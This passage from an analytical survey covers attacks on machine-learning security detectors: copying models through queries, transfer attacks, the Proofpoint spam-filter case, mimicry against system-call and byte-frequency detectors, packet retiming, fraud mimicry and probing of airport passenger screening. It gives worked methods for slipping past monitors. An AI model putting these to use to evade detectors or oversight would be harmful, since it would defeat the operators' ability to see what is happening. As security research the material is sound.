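ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*·*x* + *β*

Each answer therefore gives the attacker one linear equation in the unknown weights. A detector with *d* features has *d* weights and one constant, so the attacker can find them all with *d* + 1 suitable queries.

Suppose the detector from the previous section, which raises an alarm when 2*a* + *b* exceeds 12, reports a confidence based on 2*a* + *b* − 12.

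| Query (*a*, *b*) | Reported confidence | ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 0.0180 | −4 |
| (4, 2) | 0.1192 | −2 |
| (3, 3) | 0.0474 | −3 |

Raising *a* by one adds 2 to the last column and raising *b* by one adds 1, so the weights are 2 and 1, and the constant must be −12. The attacker learns all three numbers from three queries, none of which sets off an alarm. With yes-or-no answers, learning even the ratio of the weights took a longer search. Penalties for flagged queries therefore don't protect a detector that reports exact scores for unflagged ones.

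Tramèr and colleagues copied logistic regression models with 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies gave the same label as the originals on every input tested. Copying a small neural network with 2,225 unknown weights took 11,125 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of realistic inputs.

A *decision tree* applies a series of tests to the features and gives a fixed answer at the end of each path, so equations don't help the attacker copy it. But the exact confidence value often differs from one path to the next, so it can identify the path. The attacker can work out the tests by changing one feature at a time and watching for a new value.

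The attacks also worked on live services. The quickest took 278 queries and 28 seconds, against an Amazon model trained on artificial data with only two features. The slowest took 4,013 queries and 35 minutes, against a BigML decision tree trained on a survey about steak. Amazon charged 15 cents for the 1,485 queries used to copy another model. Tramèr and colleagues set up the target models in their own accounts, and none was a security product with staff watching for suspicious queries.

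### Copying from labels alone

Withholding the scores makes copying slower. Lowd and Meek's line searches took about 2,050 queries on average to copy a logistic regression model, 50 times as many as were needed with scores. Tramèr and colleagues used fewer queries by training the copy in rounds. They first trained a model on the answers to random queries, then in each later round queried the points where the model was least certain. After 827 queries on average, the copy agreed with the original on more than 99% of inputs. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes later attacks that also use earlier answers to choose more informative queries, and so need fewer of them.

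Neural networks were much harder. At 100 queries for every unknown weight, or 108,200 per network on average, the copies reached about 99% agreement.

Those results are ten years old, and most of the models were tiny. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) copied image classifiers with roughly 5 to 21 million weights, again using only labels. The classifiers sorted small pictures into ten classes. The table shows how often copies that shared one design agreed with three different targets. These copies had a head start from prior training on a large public image collection.

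| Pictures used as queries | Agreement after 1,000 queries | Agreement after 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| From the target's own data set | 81–83% | 92–95% |
| Similar public pictures | 69–73% | 88–92% |
| Artificial pictures | 66–67% | 74–79% |

At the 2016 rate of 100 queries per weight, copying even the smallest of these targets would have taken 500 million queries. Oliynyk and colleagues argue that the difficulty of the task matters more than the size of the target, so a large model may not be hard to copy.

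Artificial pictures produced the worst copies and made them look better than they were. In one case, a copy agreed with its target on 97.5% of the artificial pictures that the attacker had set aside for checking, but on only 74% of real ones.

An explanation can reveal more than a label. A *counterfactual explanation* tells a user what change to the input would have altered the decision, such as how much more income a loan applicant would have needed. For the two-feature detector, the nearest unflagged event to (5, 8), measured in a straight line, is (2.6, 6.8). This one answer gives the attacker a point on the boundary, and the changes of 2.4 in *a* and 1.2 in *b* show that *a* has twice the weight of *b*. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports new upper limits on the number of queries needed to recover a linear classifier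 this way. The attacker also needs some ordinary queries if the service gives *robust* counterfactuals, which leave a safety margin beyond the boundary.

### Where a copy goes wrong

A copy can agree with its target on most inputs and still miss many of the target's mistakes, which make up the blind spots an attacker needs for evasion. Oliynyk and colleagues trained some copies on 45,000 of the target's own training pictures and gave them the same design as the target. Even with these advantages, the copies matched only 21–51% of the labels the target got wrong, compared with 95–98% of those it got right. Any competent model labels most pictures correctly, so a copy can match the target's correct labels just by learning the task.

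The percentages don't apply directly to a detector. With ten classes, two models can both be wrong and still disagree, but with only "alarm" and "no alarm", two wrong answers always match. Whether a copy shares a blind spot also depends on the cause. If a detector cannot tell a backup from a theft because it only counts bytes, every copy that also only counts bytes will have the same problem. A miss caused by chance in one training run is less likely to appear in the copy.

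How closely a copy agrees with the original also depends on which inputs the tester chooses. In one of the 2016 tests, a copied decision tree for spam matched the original on 100% of random inputs but only 87% of realistic ones. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit model explanations, warns that a copy can also do very well on ordinary data yet lack branches of the tree that such data never reach. An attacker cares about agreement in the region around their own attack, which neither average measures.

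### Why attacks carry over, and when they fail

An attack *transfers* if the attacker designs it on one model and it also works on another. Even a rough copy of the detector can be enough for this. Tramèr and colleagues describe a parallel study by Papernot and colleagues, who settled for copies that agreed with the original neural network about 80% of the time. Attacks designed on those copies still had a high probability of fooling the original.

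Models trained on similar data tend to rely on the same features, because those features predict well in the data. If many of these features are non-robust in the sense Ilyas and colleagues described, a change that fools one model will often fool another, even one with a different design.

Suppose the attacker's copy of the two-feature detector has one weight wrong and raises an alarm when 1.5*a* + *b* exceeds 12. Over all events with both features between 0 and 10, it agrees with the real detector about 88% of the time. The disagreements all lie between the two boundaries, where an attacker who changes their attack as little as possible is likely to end up. Starting from (5, 8), they lower *a* to 2.6, where the copy no longer flags the event. The real detector gives (2.6, 8) a score of 13.2 and raises an alarm. If they lower *a* to 1.5, the real score drops to 11 and the attack gets through,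 but they have changed *a* by 3.5 when 3 would have been enough. Going further past the copy's boundary makes the attack more likely to evade the real detector, but each extra change makes the attack less useful.

Overshooting may not help if the copy uses different features from the real detector or was trained on very different data. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (network intrusion detection systems), argue that transfer often fails because traffic and models vary from network to network. They did not measure how often it fails. The argument is most convincing for anomaly detectors, since traffic that is normal in one company may be very unusual in another.

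### The Proofpoint spam filter

In 2019, security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers copied part of a commercial spam filter made by Proofpoint, an email security company. Proofpoint put details of the filter's scoring, which customers used to see how a message had been scored, in message headers, the technical lines that mail programs usually hide. Pearce and Landers collected these scores, trained a model on them and presented the work at DerbyCon, a security conference. *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019), a short note on their code, describes the code's purpose as taking scored data and creating a "copy-cat model for abuse".

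The US government's National Vulnerability Database added the flaw in March 2020. Its entry, *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), states that an attacker could use insights from the copy to write emails that score better, in order to deliver malicious messages.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) accepted that the flaw affected all versions of the company's Email Protection product but rated its severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. The copied score was an intermediate value in one spam engine, and the product did not use it directly to block mail. The engine played no part in detecting viruses. Most customers also used a newer engine, which updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient, and the company updated its spam rules every five minutes. Proofpoint advised customers to prevent scores from being sent back to outside senders, and said they could remove the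 scores from headers altogether without making the filter less effective.

Proofpoint had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but its point about the intermediate score is sound, because a copy of one component cannot reliably predict a decision that depends on several. Scoring each recipient's mail differently also makes attacks less likely to transfer from the copy to the real system. The argument about frequent rule updates is weaker, because new rules may not change the behavior the copy has learned, and Proofpoint gave no figures for how quickly a copy would become outdated.

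A later summary in AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, says that the researchers used their copy to bypass the live system and that their malicious emails went undetected. But the government record describes only what an attacker could do, and the researchers' note doesn't mention any message getting through. The case is good evidence that outsiders could copy a commercial filter's scores, but much weaker evidence that they could reliably evade the whole product.

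### Watching how hard the detector works

Ennaji and colleagues propose an attack on network intrusion detectors that works without a copy of the detector or direct answers from it. The attacker slightly changes network traffic and watches the detector's response time, processor use, memory use, dropped packets and processing delays. The attacker then uses statistical tests to link sudden shifts in these measurements to particular traffic features, and alters only those features. The features identified were the duration of a connection, its total number of packets, and its bytes and packets per second.

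The target was a *random forest*, which combines many decision trees. Ennaji and colleagues trained it themselves on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public data set of more than 16 million simulated connections. After the attack, the share of harmful connections that the detector caught fell from 97% to 44%, and its overall accuracy fell from 99.25% to 48%.

The paper describes the attack as strictly black-box, with minimal interaction. But an outsider normally can't see a detector's processor or memory use, so the attacker would already need some access to the machine or its monitoring data. The paper also doesn't count the interactions, and each series of measurements it analyses appears to have 5,000 points.

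The study also leaves open whether the attack would work on real traffic. The method calls for sending altered packets back into the network, but the results come from changing only the numerical features of connections. Ennaji and colleagues did not check whether the altered attacks would still function as attacks.

The reported figures are also hard to reconcile, because those from before the attack fit a test set in which about one connection in eight is harmful, and those from after it fit one in which half are. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from a change in the test data.

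To support their claim that the attack is almost undetectable, Ennaji and colleagues trained a second anomaly detector, which caught only 16% of the altered traffic. But that detector's training data included altered traffic, which would tend to make such traffic look normal. An operator would also quickly notice the main detector's false alarms. Its reported accuracy, precision and detection rate after the attack imply that it flagged nearly half of all harmless connections.

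## Making an intrusion look like normal activity

An attacker with a good copy of a detector can tell which events would raise no alarm, but still has to find one that does the intended harm. One approach is *mimicry*, giving an attack the statistics of normal activity. In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) worked out how to search for such attacks against detectors that monitor system calls.

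### Hiding among system calls

Wagner and Soto targeted pH, a detector related to stide, because it was the only one of its kind whose full source code they could get. Like stide, pH learns runs of six system calls. It raises alarms and also slows suspicious programs down. The delay doubles with each unfamiliar run in the last 128 calls, so ten unfamiliar runs multiply it by 1,024.

pH looks at which calls a program makes and in what order. It ignores the arguments, so opening a shared library looks the same as opening the password file. It also ignores whether a call succeeds. An attacker can therefore pad an attack with calls that fail or have no useful effect, and Wagner and Soto found that almost any system call could serve as padding.

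Suppose a detector checks pairs of consecutive events and has learned AB, BC, CD and DA, and an attack needs A followed by D. The detector flags AD because the pair is unfamiliar. If B and C do nothing, the attacker can insert them to make ABCD, which has the same effect and contains only familiar pairs. But if the attack also needs F, and F never occurred in training, this padding can't hide it, because every version of the attack will contain an unfamiliar pair.

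Wagner and Soto stated the general condition in terms of two sets. Let *A* be all the sequences that the detector accepts and *M* all the sequences that achieve the attacker's goal. A hidden attack exists exactly when

*A* ∩ *M* ≠ ∅

that is, when at least one sequence belongs to both sets. For pH, both sets can take the form of a finite-state machine, a diagram of states and permitted steps. Each state in the detector's machine is the last five calls, and each stored run of six permits one step to a new state. A standard algorithm combines the two machines and looks for a path through both, which took less than a second in their tests. A defender can run the same search to find out whether a known attack could hide.

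The experiment used pH trained on a Linux file-transfer server that handled hundreds of large downloads over two days. pH detected an existing attack program that made 15 system calls. The first search found no way to hide the attack, even after nine repeated calls were merged into one. No path through the normal data could reach three of the remaining calls.

They removed those three calls and settled for a different goal. The original attack gave the intruder interactive control of the machine, while the new one made one fixed change, adding a hidden administrator account to the password file. The new attack needed eight calls, which the search program placed in a sequence of about 135 with no unfamiliar runs, so no alarm threshold would have caught it. Finding the sequence took a few hours once the software was written.

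Wagner and Soto checked the result by running the sequence through stide with the same training data. They did not build a working attack, so the experiment showed that pH would accept the sequence but did not test whether it would work on a real server. They also assumed that the intruder could take control of the program without leaving a trace, arguing that this is often true because exploiting a memory error need not involve any system calls. Later experiments on Unix programs showed that the break-in itself can cause anomalies, particularly if it is long.

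The attacker also needs to know what the detector has learned. Wagner and Soto suggested approximating this by collecting normal records from several similar machines and keeping only the behaviour common to all of them. The resulting copy would be incomplete, but the gaps would only reduce the attacker's options. The dangerous errors are those where the copy accepts a run absent from the real detector's training data.

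The detector limited the damage in this case because the intruder had to give up interactive control. But two days of downloads are a narrow sample of what a file server does. With more varied traffic, pH would have learned more runs, which would have reduced false alarms but also given the intruder more material for padding.

Later detectors recorded more about each call, including the program's position in its own code and the chain of functions that led to the call. Kruegel, Kirda and colleagues presented a way to evade these detectors too in *Automating Mimicry Attacks Using Static Binary Analysis* (2005). They noted general agreement that the extra information makes attacks harder, but said it was less clear how much harder.

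### Moving an attack into a known blind spot

Wagner and Soto took an attack and searched for a version that the detector would accept. *Undermining an Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection System Using Common Exploits* (Tan, Killourhy and Maxion, 2002) instead starts from a weakness in the detector stide and alters attacks to exploit it. Stide cannot recognize a foreign sequence that is longer than its window.

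An ordinary attack may contain an unfamiliar run of only two or three system calls, which stide will detect with a window of six. The attacker changes how the attack carries out its task until the shortest unfamiliar run has at least seven calls. The attack as a whole is still abnormal, but stide misses it because it checks only six calls at a time.

This kind of evasion depends on the window length. If the operator switches to a window of seven or more, the detector can catch a sequence that was just long enough to escape, but it also raises more false alarms. A longer window might also expose Wagner and Soto's sequence. All its runs of six had occurred in training, but some of its longer runs may not have. Wagner and Soto did not test the new version of pH with a window of nine, which came out after their experiment.

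An attacker can also let an intrusion raise an alarm but try to make the alarm misleading. If a serious intrusion leaves the traces of a minor one, or of a different attack, the analyst may respond to the wrong problem. The system has still detected the intrusion, but Sommer and Paxson's semantic gap helps the intruder, because the analyst cannot tell from an anomaly score what happened.

### Matching byte frequencies

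Mimicry also works against detectors that examine network traffic. *Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (Fogla, Sharif and colleagues, 2006) studied PAYL, a detector that learns how often each byte value occurs in normal packets. PAYL ignores the order of the bytes, so two packets that contain the same bytes in a different order get the same score, even if one is a web request and the other is an attack.

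In a simplified example, a detector sees only three symbols, and normal traffic is 50% A, 30% B and 20% C. An attack has ten symbols: two As, two Bs and six Cs. If the attacker can only add symbols, the attack must grow to 30 symbols for the six Cs to make up 20% of it. If the attacker can also re-encode the attack, swapping A and C gives six As, two Bs and two Cs. Adding two Bs then gives 12 symbols in roughly the normal proportions.

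Re-encoding keeps the attack short, but the attack must then include a small decoding program so that the receiving computer can turn the symbols back into the original instructions. The decoder affects the byte frequencies too, and the whole attack has to fit into packets of a normal size. The attacker also needs a reasonable estimate of the target's normal traffic.

Fogla and colleagues showed that attacks on PAYL were feasible despite these difficulties, and analysed how hard evasion is under different conditions. A detector that also records which bytes follow one another leaves the attacker less freedom. But it has to learn the frequencies of 65,536 pairs of byte values instead of 256 single values, so it needs much more training data.

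### Four constraints on a real attack

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) describes what separates a working attack from a set of numbers that fools a model. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) summarizes this framework as four kinds of constraint.

One constraint on disguising an attack is the set of *available transformations*, the changes an attacker can make. An intruder can delay their own packets but usually can't change the timing of the server's replies. Another constraint is *preserved semantics*, which means the altered attack must still do what it was meant to do. Guessing one password a day would look very normal, but 10,000 guesses would take more than 27 years.

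The third constraint is *robustness to preprocessing*. A change must survive any processing of the data before the detector examines it. For example, adding blank spaces to a spam message is pointless if the filter removes them first. The last constraint is *plausibility*: the altered object should not look obviously strange. A page of unrelated text at the end of an email may fool a filter, but the recipient will notice it.

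Changing a real object usually affects several features at once, including some the attacker wanted to leave alone. Pierazzi and colleagues called these unintended changes *side-effect features*. Suppose an attack sends four packets of 100, 200, 100 and 200 bytes over three seconds. The detector treats a largest packet of only 200 bytes as suspicious, so the attacker adds 600 bytes to the last one. This also doubles the total bytes and the mean packet size and, on a slow connection, makes the attack half a second longer.

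| Feature | Before padding | After padding |
|---|---|---|
| Largest packet | 200 bytes | 800 bytes |
| Total size | 600 bytes | 1,200 bytes |
| Average packet size | 150 bytes | 300 bytes |
| Duration | 3 seconds | 3.5 seconds |
| Bytes per second | 200 | 343 |

The attacker wanted to change only the first row. If the detector flags anything above 300 bytes per second, the padding avoids one alarm but triggers another. The attacker could spread the packets over a longer period, but that would change the duration and the gaps between packets.

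An experiment that edits feature values directly avoids this difficulty because it can set the largest packet to 800 bytes and leave the total at 600 bytes, although no real connection could have those values.

### Feature values and real traffic

Three studies from 2026 show how much the results depend on what the researchers changed. *SAGE-5GC*, by Manca, Scano and colleagues, tested anomaly detectors for the core of a 5G mobile network, the part that handles authentication and sets up sessions. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, by Atif and Ali, compared XGBoost, a model built from decision trees, with a small language model that reads each connection's features as text. Ennaji and colleagues studied detectors for industrial networks.

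| Study | What the researchers changed | Test data | What the attacker has | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manca and colleagues | Feature values of packets | 1,085 attack packets from a 5G data set | The features, the detector's scores and 100 queries per packet | 0–100% evasion, depending on the detector |
| Atif and Ali | Feature values of connections | 15,000 attack connections from one network | The average normal connection in the training data; no queries | XGBoost's detection rate fell from 99.9% to 45% at worst |
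| Ennaji and colleagues | Packet times in recorded traffic | 14 attack categories from two industrial data sets | Control of the attack's timing and a guess at the detector's time windows; no queries | About 0–96% evasion, depending on the attack and detector |

#### The 5G study

Manca and colleagues tested 12 detectors and four combinations of them. A single random change to each packet rarely worked, but a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the most successful candidates, did much better. Before the attack, the four combinations caught essentially every malicious packet. With unscaled features, the algorithm found feature values that got at least 98% of the packets past each combination.

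In the same test, the algorithm failed completely against four single detectors. But these detectors had caught only 51–78% of the undisguised attacks, so an intruder would often have got past them without the algorithm. Rescaling the features protected some other detectors, reducing evasion of one from 100% to zero, but several remained completely exposed.

Nearly 95% of the attack packets came from one type of attack, a flood of control messages. The other four types had between 12 and 22 packets each, so an overall evasion rate is a poor measure of how well they evaded detection. The attacker was also allowed a generous number of queries, more than 100,000 if it used the full allowance on every packet, and the experiment attached no penalty to any alarms they might cause.

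Manca and colleagues hand-picked the features they believed an attacker could change without breaking the attack. They acknowledge that they did not turn the altered values back into complete traffic that could be replayed on a network. They also studied only one protocol.

#### The comparison with a language model

Atif and Ali used a much simpler attack. If *x* is a feature of the attack and *μ* is its average over normal connections, the altered value is

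*x*′ = (1 − *ε*)*x* + *εμ*

where *ε* sets how far the attack moves toward normal. For example, if an attack has 10 packets, the average normal connection has 60 and *ε* is 0.2, the altered attack has 20. Atif and Ali changed 23 of the 29 features this way and kept the rest fixed. They also ruled out some impossible values, such as negative byte counts.

XGBoost did worst at *ε* = 0.2, where it caught only 45% of attacks. It recovered somewhat at 0.4, then got worse again. Making an attack look more normal on every feature therefore did not always make it less likely to be flagged. Atif and Ali suggest this is because a tree model's decisions change abruptly at particular feature values, though they did not test the explanation. At its worst, the language model still caught about 81% of attacks.

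At *ε* = 1, every changeable feature equals the normal average. XGBoost classified this connection as normal, but the language model still classified it as an attack. Atif and Ali exclude the result from their conclusions because it is a single decision repeated 15,000 times. However, an average of normal connections need not resemble any real one. For example, a mixture of short web requests and long backups might average out to a medium-sized transfer that nobody makes. The language model may therefore have been responding partly to unusual combinations of values, which would make it look more robust than it is. Atif and Ali say that a stronger attacker would imitate a nearby normal connection instead.

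The researchers trained the language model only once for this test, compared with four times for XGBoost, and used one network. They warn that a real attacker may be unable to produce some of the altered connections, and they call their results an upper bound on robustness for this reason. But impossible changes would make a detector look *less* robust than it is, while the weakness of the attack makes it look more robust, so the figures aren't a bound in either direction.

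#### Changing the timing of real packets

Ennaji and colleagues changed when packets were sent, then recalculated the features from the altered recordings. Many detectors divide time into fixed windows and examine each one separately. Suppose a detector counts packets in 10-second windows and raises an alarm when a window contains more than 10 packets. If 12 packets arrive near the end of one window, delaying four of them until the next gives counts of eight and four. The attack sends the same data, but neither window triggers an alarm.

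The attack barely worked for some types of malicious activity. In one of the two data sets, no detector missed more than about 1.4% of the flood, scanning or password-attack windows it had previously caught, even at the largest time shifts. For ransomware, a neural network missed 41% of the windows it had previously caught, and the two tree-based detectors missed 6%. In the other data set, two kinds of slow denial-of-service attack evaded detection in 79–96% of windows.

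These high rates are measured per window, while an operator cares about whole attacks. If all the packets move out of a window, the study counts the empty window as evaded, even though the packets arrive in another window, where the detector may flag them. Ennaji and colleagues acknowledge that empty windows account for part of the evasion success with slow attacks. They also retimed the attacks by editing recordings and did not run them against live equipment to check that they still worked.

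Larger time shifts also made the attack easier to notice. In tests on one category, about 84% of the altered traffic got past all four extra checks for timing manipulation at the smallest shifts, but only 34% did at the largest. An attacker who wants to hide from both the original detector and the timing checks has to accept a smaller effect.

Ennaji and colleagues describe a more alarming earlier method, TANTRA (2022), which learns the gaps between packets in a target network's normal traffic and spaces an attack's packets to match. It evaded three detectors an average of 99.99% of the time across eight attacks, without changing the contents of any packet. But the attacker needs a recording of the network's normal traffic, and the method doesn't limit how far it shifts a packet from its original time, so an attack that depends on speed may no longer work.

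Controlling only some of the sensors can also seriously hinder an attacker. Some detectors in industrial plants compare readings from many sensors, and an attacker might try to hide by replaying old, normal readings from the sensors they control. Ennaji and colleagues cite work by Erba and colleagues in which replay performed poorly when the attacker controlled fewer than 95% of the readings. The replayed values were normal on their own but presumably no longer agreed with the other readings. Attacks that learned how the sensors were related could still succeed.

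### Why feature-space results run high

A complete search of feature space would give only an upper bound on what an intruder could achieve, because many combinations of feature values do not correspond to any working attack.

Published evasion rates can also be too low, because researchers don't try every way of disguising an attack. Atif and Ali's attack moved every connection toward the same point, and a different target might have hidden more of them. A feature-space rate, whether high or low, is weak evidence about whether intruders can evade a detector.

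Ennaji and colleagues tried to measure how often direct editing produces impossible traffic. They compared their attack with simpler ones that changed feature values freely, and checked whether packet counts, durations and gaps were consistent with one another. The simpler attacks failed this check in roughly 44–67% of windows. The check also wrongly rejected some windows from the retimed recordings, whose features must have been arithmetically possible because they came from actual packets. Ennaji and colleagues attribute this to windows with very few packets.

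Attackers' limited access is another reason for the difference. The same paper cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who found that attackers can rarely read or write a deployed detector's features. An intruder controls some of the traffic, and the monitoring system calculates the features afterwards.

Experiments in feature space may also rank detectors in the wrong order. Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested three models with methods that treat features as continuous numbers and change them slightly. A random forest was 99.98% accurate on unaltered data but lost 73 percentage points at the smallest change tested, while one of the neural networks kept 95.5% accuracy. The features included ports and connection identifiers, for which a small numerical change may be meaningless.

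In Ennaji and colleagues' tests with actual packets, the neural network's performance usually fell the most, and the random forest's often fell less. The two studies used different data, models and attacks, and Ennaji and colleagues call their ranking suggestive. Still, an operator who chooses a detector from feature-space results alone could easily pick the wrong one.

### Stealing less to stay hidden

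Mimicry constrains the attacker differently in bank fraud, where the amount stolen is one of the things the detector measures. Suppose a customer makes ten payments a month, averaging 100 euros with a standard deviation of 40. The bank flags any payment above 220 euros, three standard deviations above the mean. A thief with the customer's login details wants 5,000 euros. A single transfer of that amount would set off an alarm, and the thief would need at least 23 transfers to keep each one within the 220-euro limit.

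The thief is worse off if the bank also watches monthly totals. If the payments are independent, the total has a mean of 1,000 euros and a standard deviation of about 126, so an alarm set at three standard deviations triggers near 1,380. In an average month, the thief can take about 380 euros without triggering it. Stealing 5,000 would take more than 13 months, and the customer could notice at any time. Trying to get the bank's model to gradually accept the extra payments would be an attack on the training data.

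*Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System* (Carminati, Polino and colleagues, 2018) examined this kind of attack on Banksealer, a system that models customers' spending habits and helps analysts decide which transactions to investigate. Banksealer also looks for changes over time, because a series of payments can be suspicious even if each one looks normal. The researchers built a tool that disguised fraudulent transactions as normal spending and tested it with data from a large Italian bank. They confirmed that an attacker who knew how the models worked could carry out mimicry attacks, and examined the cost and effort involved.

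How much an attacker gives up by blending in depends on the goal. A thief who must keep every payment small to avoid detection steals less money. An intruder may need only one successful action, such as adding the administrator account in Wagner and Soto's experiment, and can surround it with as much harmless activity as it takes to evade the detector.

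## Probing an airport passenger screening system

When a security system screens people, a group of attackers can find out which of its members the system already classifies as harmless and send one of them. The group doesn't have to change its attack to suit the detector, as a thief does when imitating a customer's spending. Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) argued in *Carnival Booth* that this tactic made a US airport screening system less secure than searching passengers at random.

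The Federal Aviation Administration introduced the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS, or CAPPS in later papers) in 1999. It compared data on each passenger's ticket purchases with a secret profile and selected a few percent of travellers for extra screening. Before September 11, 2001, that meant scanning their checked bags for explosives. Afterwards, it could also mean searching their clothes and hand luggage.

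The government kept the details of CAPS secret, so Chakrabarti and Strauss reconstructed the system from news articles, interviews with airport staff, a government commission's report, leaks in the congressional record and prototypes from companies bidding to build later versions. They concluded that it gave each passenger a score, selected the top 3–8% on each flight and added a small random sample. They thought it probably used a neural network. An error about the neural network would hardly matter, because their argument works for any scoring method, but an error about how the system ranked passengers would matter more.

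### The case for random selection

In the scheme the paper describes, a member of the group takes an ordinary flight with nothing illegal in their luggage and notes whether they get extra checks. If they do, the group tries somebody else. Once a member has repeatedly flown without extra checks, the group sends that person on the real attack. The paper's title refers to a fairground stall because there, too, anyone can step up and see whether they have won. In formal query theory, each trial flight is a harmless query.

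The scheme depends on people knowing when the system has selected them, and a hand search is hard to miss. Chakrabarti and Strauss cite Charles Simonyi, a Microsoft executive, who wrote in 1997 about realising that airport staff unpacked his bags on every trip because of a label his airline had put on them. That was two years before the date they give for CAPS, so his story is better evidence about selection in general than about this system.

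Scores also have to stay fairly stable between the trial and the attack. Chakrabarti and Strauss inferred that they did, because the Department of Justice reviewed the profile only periodically and it presumably didn't change between reviews.

The group needs enough varied members for at least one to score low. As evidence, the paper lists people as different as John Walker Lindh, a young Californian who fought for the Taliban, and Ted Kaczynski. The list shows that terrorists vary, but most of the people on it were unconnected. A single cell, whose members may have recruited their friends and relatives, could be much more uniform.

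Finally, the system has to score members independently, so that each new recruit's chance of a low score doesn't depend on how many others the system has already selected. Chakrabarti and Strauss did not defend this assumption, and it later became one of the main points of dispute.

Suppose all four premises hold and an airport has enough staff to search 8% of passengers thoroughly. If it chooses them all at random, everyone faces an 8% chance of a search, and probing doesn't change that. If it chooses 6% by profile and 2% at random, a person known to score low faces only a 2% chance.

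The effect on arrests is smaller than this suggests. Chakrabarti and Strauss assumed, arbitrarily, that basic screening catches 25% of armed attackers and a thorough search catches 75%. Random selection then catches 0.08 × 75% + 0.92 × 25% = 29% of them. With the profile, an attacker who is certain to score low has a 0.02 × 75% + 0.98 × 25% = 26% chance of arrest. Most arrests come from basic screening under either system. Chakrabarti and Strauss call the gap between 29% and 26% four percentage points, but it is three.

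The profile does much better against attackers who haven't probed. CAPS flagged six of the 19 September 11 hijackers, or 32%. At that selection rate, the same assumptions give a 42% chance of arrest, 13 percentage points higher than with random selection. On these numbers, random selection would be better only if more than about four in five attackers had probed successfully.

Chakrabarti and Strauss believed that attackers already knew the method, citing a *Newsweek* report that the hijackers had rehearsed on the flights they later took. But the group evidently did not exclude members whom CAPS flagged, since it sent six of them. It had little reason to exclude them, because the extra checks then covered only checked bags and the hijackers carried their weapons on board.

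### The simulation

Nobody outside the government knew how CAPS scores were distributed, so Chakrabarti and Strauss tried several possibilities. They assumed that scores followed bell curves and that attackers scored higher on average than other passengers. For a moderately good profile, they set the average at 50 out of 100 for attackers and 30 for other passengers. For a highly tuned one, they used 70 and 20. The standard deviation was 20 in both cases.

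Chakrabarti and Strauss simulated 7,000 attacks for every setting and every number of trial flights, with 75 randomly generated passengers alongside the group's member on each trial. They believed that CAPS ranked people against others on the same flight, so a member could avoid extra checks on a single flight by luck. After four flights without extra checks, the system caught fewer attackers than random selection would have, and after six the profile was useless. The choice of averages made little difference, which led them to conclude that even a highly accurate profile would fail.

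That conclusion leaves out the risk of recruiting. The simulated group could always find another recruit. With the moderately good profile, about seven in ten recruits would score low enough to avoid selection on a typical flight, but with the highly tuned one only about one in six would. A better profile therefore means the group must recruit and trust more people before it finds someone suitable, and each of them could talk to the police.

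### When bad news stops an attack

In *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, Martonosi and Barnett (2006) objected that Chakrabarti and Strauss had ignored deterrence. An attacker who learns that the system classifies him as high-risk may give up. Martonosi and Barnett built a model with six quantities, shown here with the values from their main example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
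|---|---|---|
| *C* | Chance that the system classifies an attacker as high-risk | 60% |
| *r* | Share of low-risk passengers selected at random | 0% |
| *p*₁ | Chance that basic screening detects the weapon | 20% |
| *p*₂ | Chance that extra screening, which includes basic screening, detects it | 85% |
| *n* | Number of people who could carry out the attack | 1 |
| *T* | Lowest chance of success at which the attacker will go ahead | 25% |

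Success means boarding the aircraft with the weapon. Its probability is

(1 − *C*)(1 − *r*)(1 − *p*₁) + [*C* + (1 − *C*)*r*](1 − *p*₂)

where the first part covers an attacker who gets only basic screening and the second covers one who gets extra screening, because of either the profile or random selection. Chakrabarti and Strauss's attacker knows that he scores low, so *C* is zero and only random selection can send him to the extra search. The formula also shows that selection is pointless if *p*₁ and *p*₂ are about equal. Martonosi and Barnett complained that supporters of profiling rarely said how good the extra search was.

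In the example, an attacker who doesn't probe succeeds with probability 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 15% = 41%. This is above his threshold of 25%, so he attacks.

Now suppose the attacker takes a trial flight first. There is a 60% chance that the system selects him. With no random selection, he then knows that he is classified as high-risk and would have only a 15% chance of success, so he gives up. There is a 40% chance that the system doesn't select him, in which case he attacks with an 80% chance of success. His overall chance of success is 0.4 × 80% = 32%, nine points lower than if he hadn't probed the system.

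Airport security also stops the attacker far less often if he takes a trial flight first, 8% of the time instead of 59%. With a trial flight, he stays at home 60% of the time. Martonosi and Barnett acknowledge that he may then choose another target, but point out that the same is true of any successful security measure.

If he cannot be deterred, probing makes no difference. He attacks whatever he learns, and his chance of success is 41% either way. More generally, the effect depends on his threshold:

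| Attacker's threshold | Success without a trial flight | Success with a trial flight |
|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 41% | 41% |
| 15–41% | 41% | 32% |
| 41–80% | 0% (he never attacks) | 32% |
| Above 80% | 0% | 0% |

The third row is awkward for the argument, because a trial flight might persuade an attacker who insists on a 50% chance of success to attack when he otherwise wouldn't. Martonosi's 2005 thesis, *An Operations Research Approach to Aviation Security*, on which the paper builds, proves that a lone attacker never gains by probing. But the proof assumes that he won't take even a trial flight unless his overall chance of success, calculated in advance, is above his threshold. Here it is 32%, so he wouldn't take one. That seems an odd choice when he could learn more for the price of a ticket, especially as the thesis treats the cost of trial flights as negligible.

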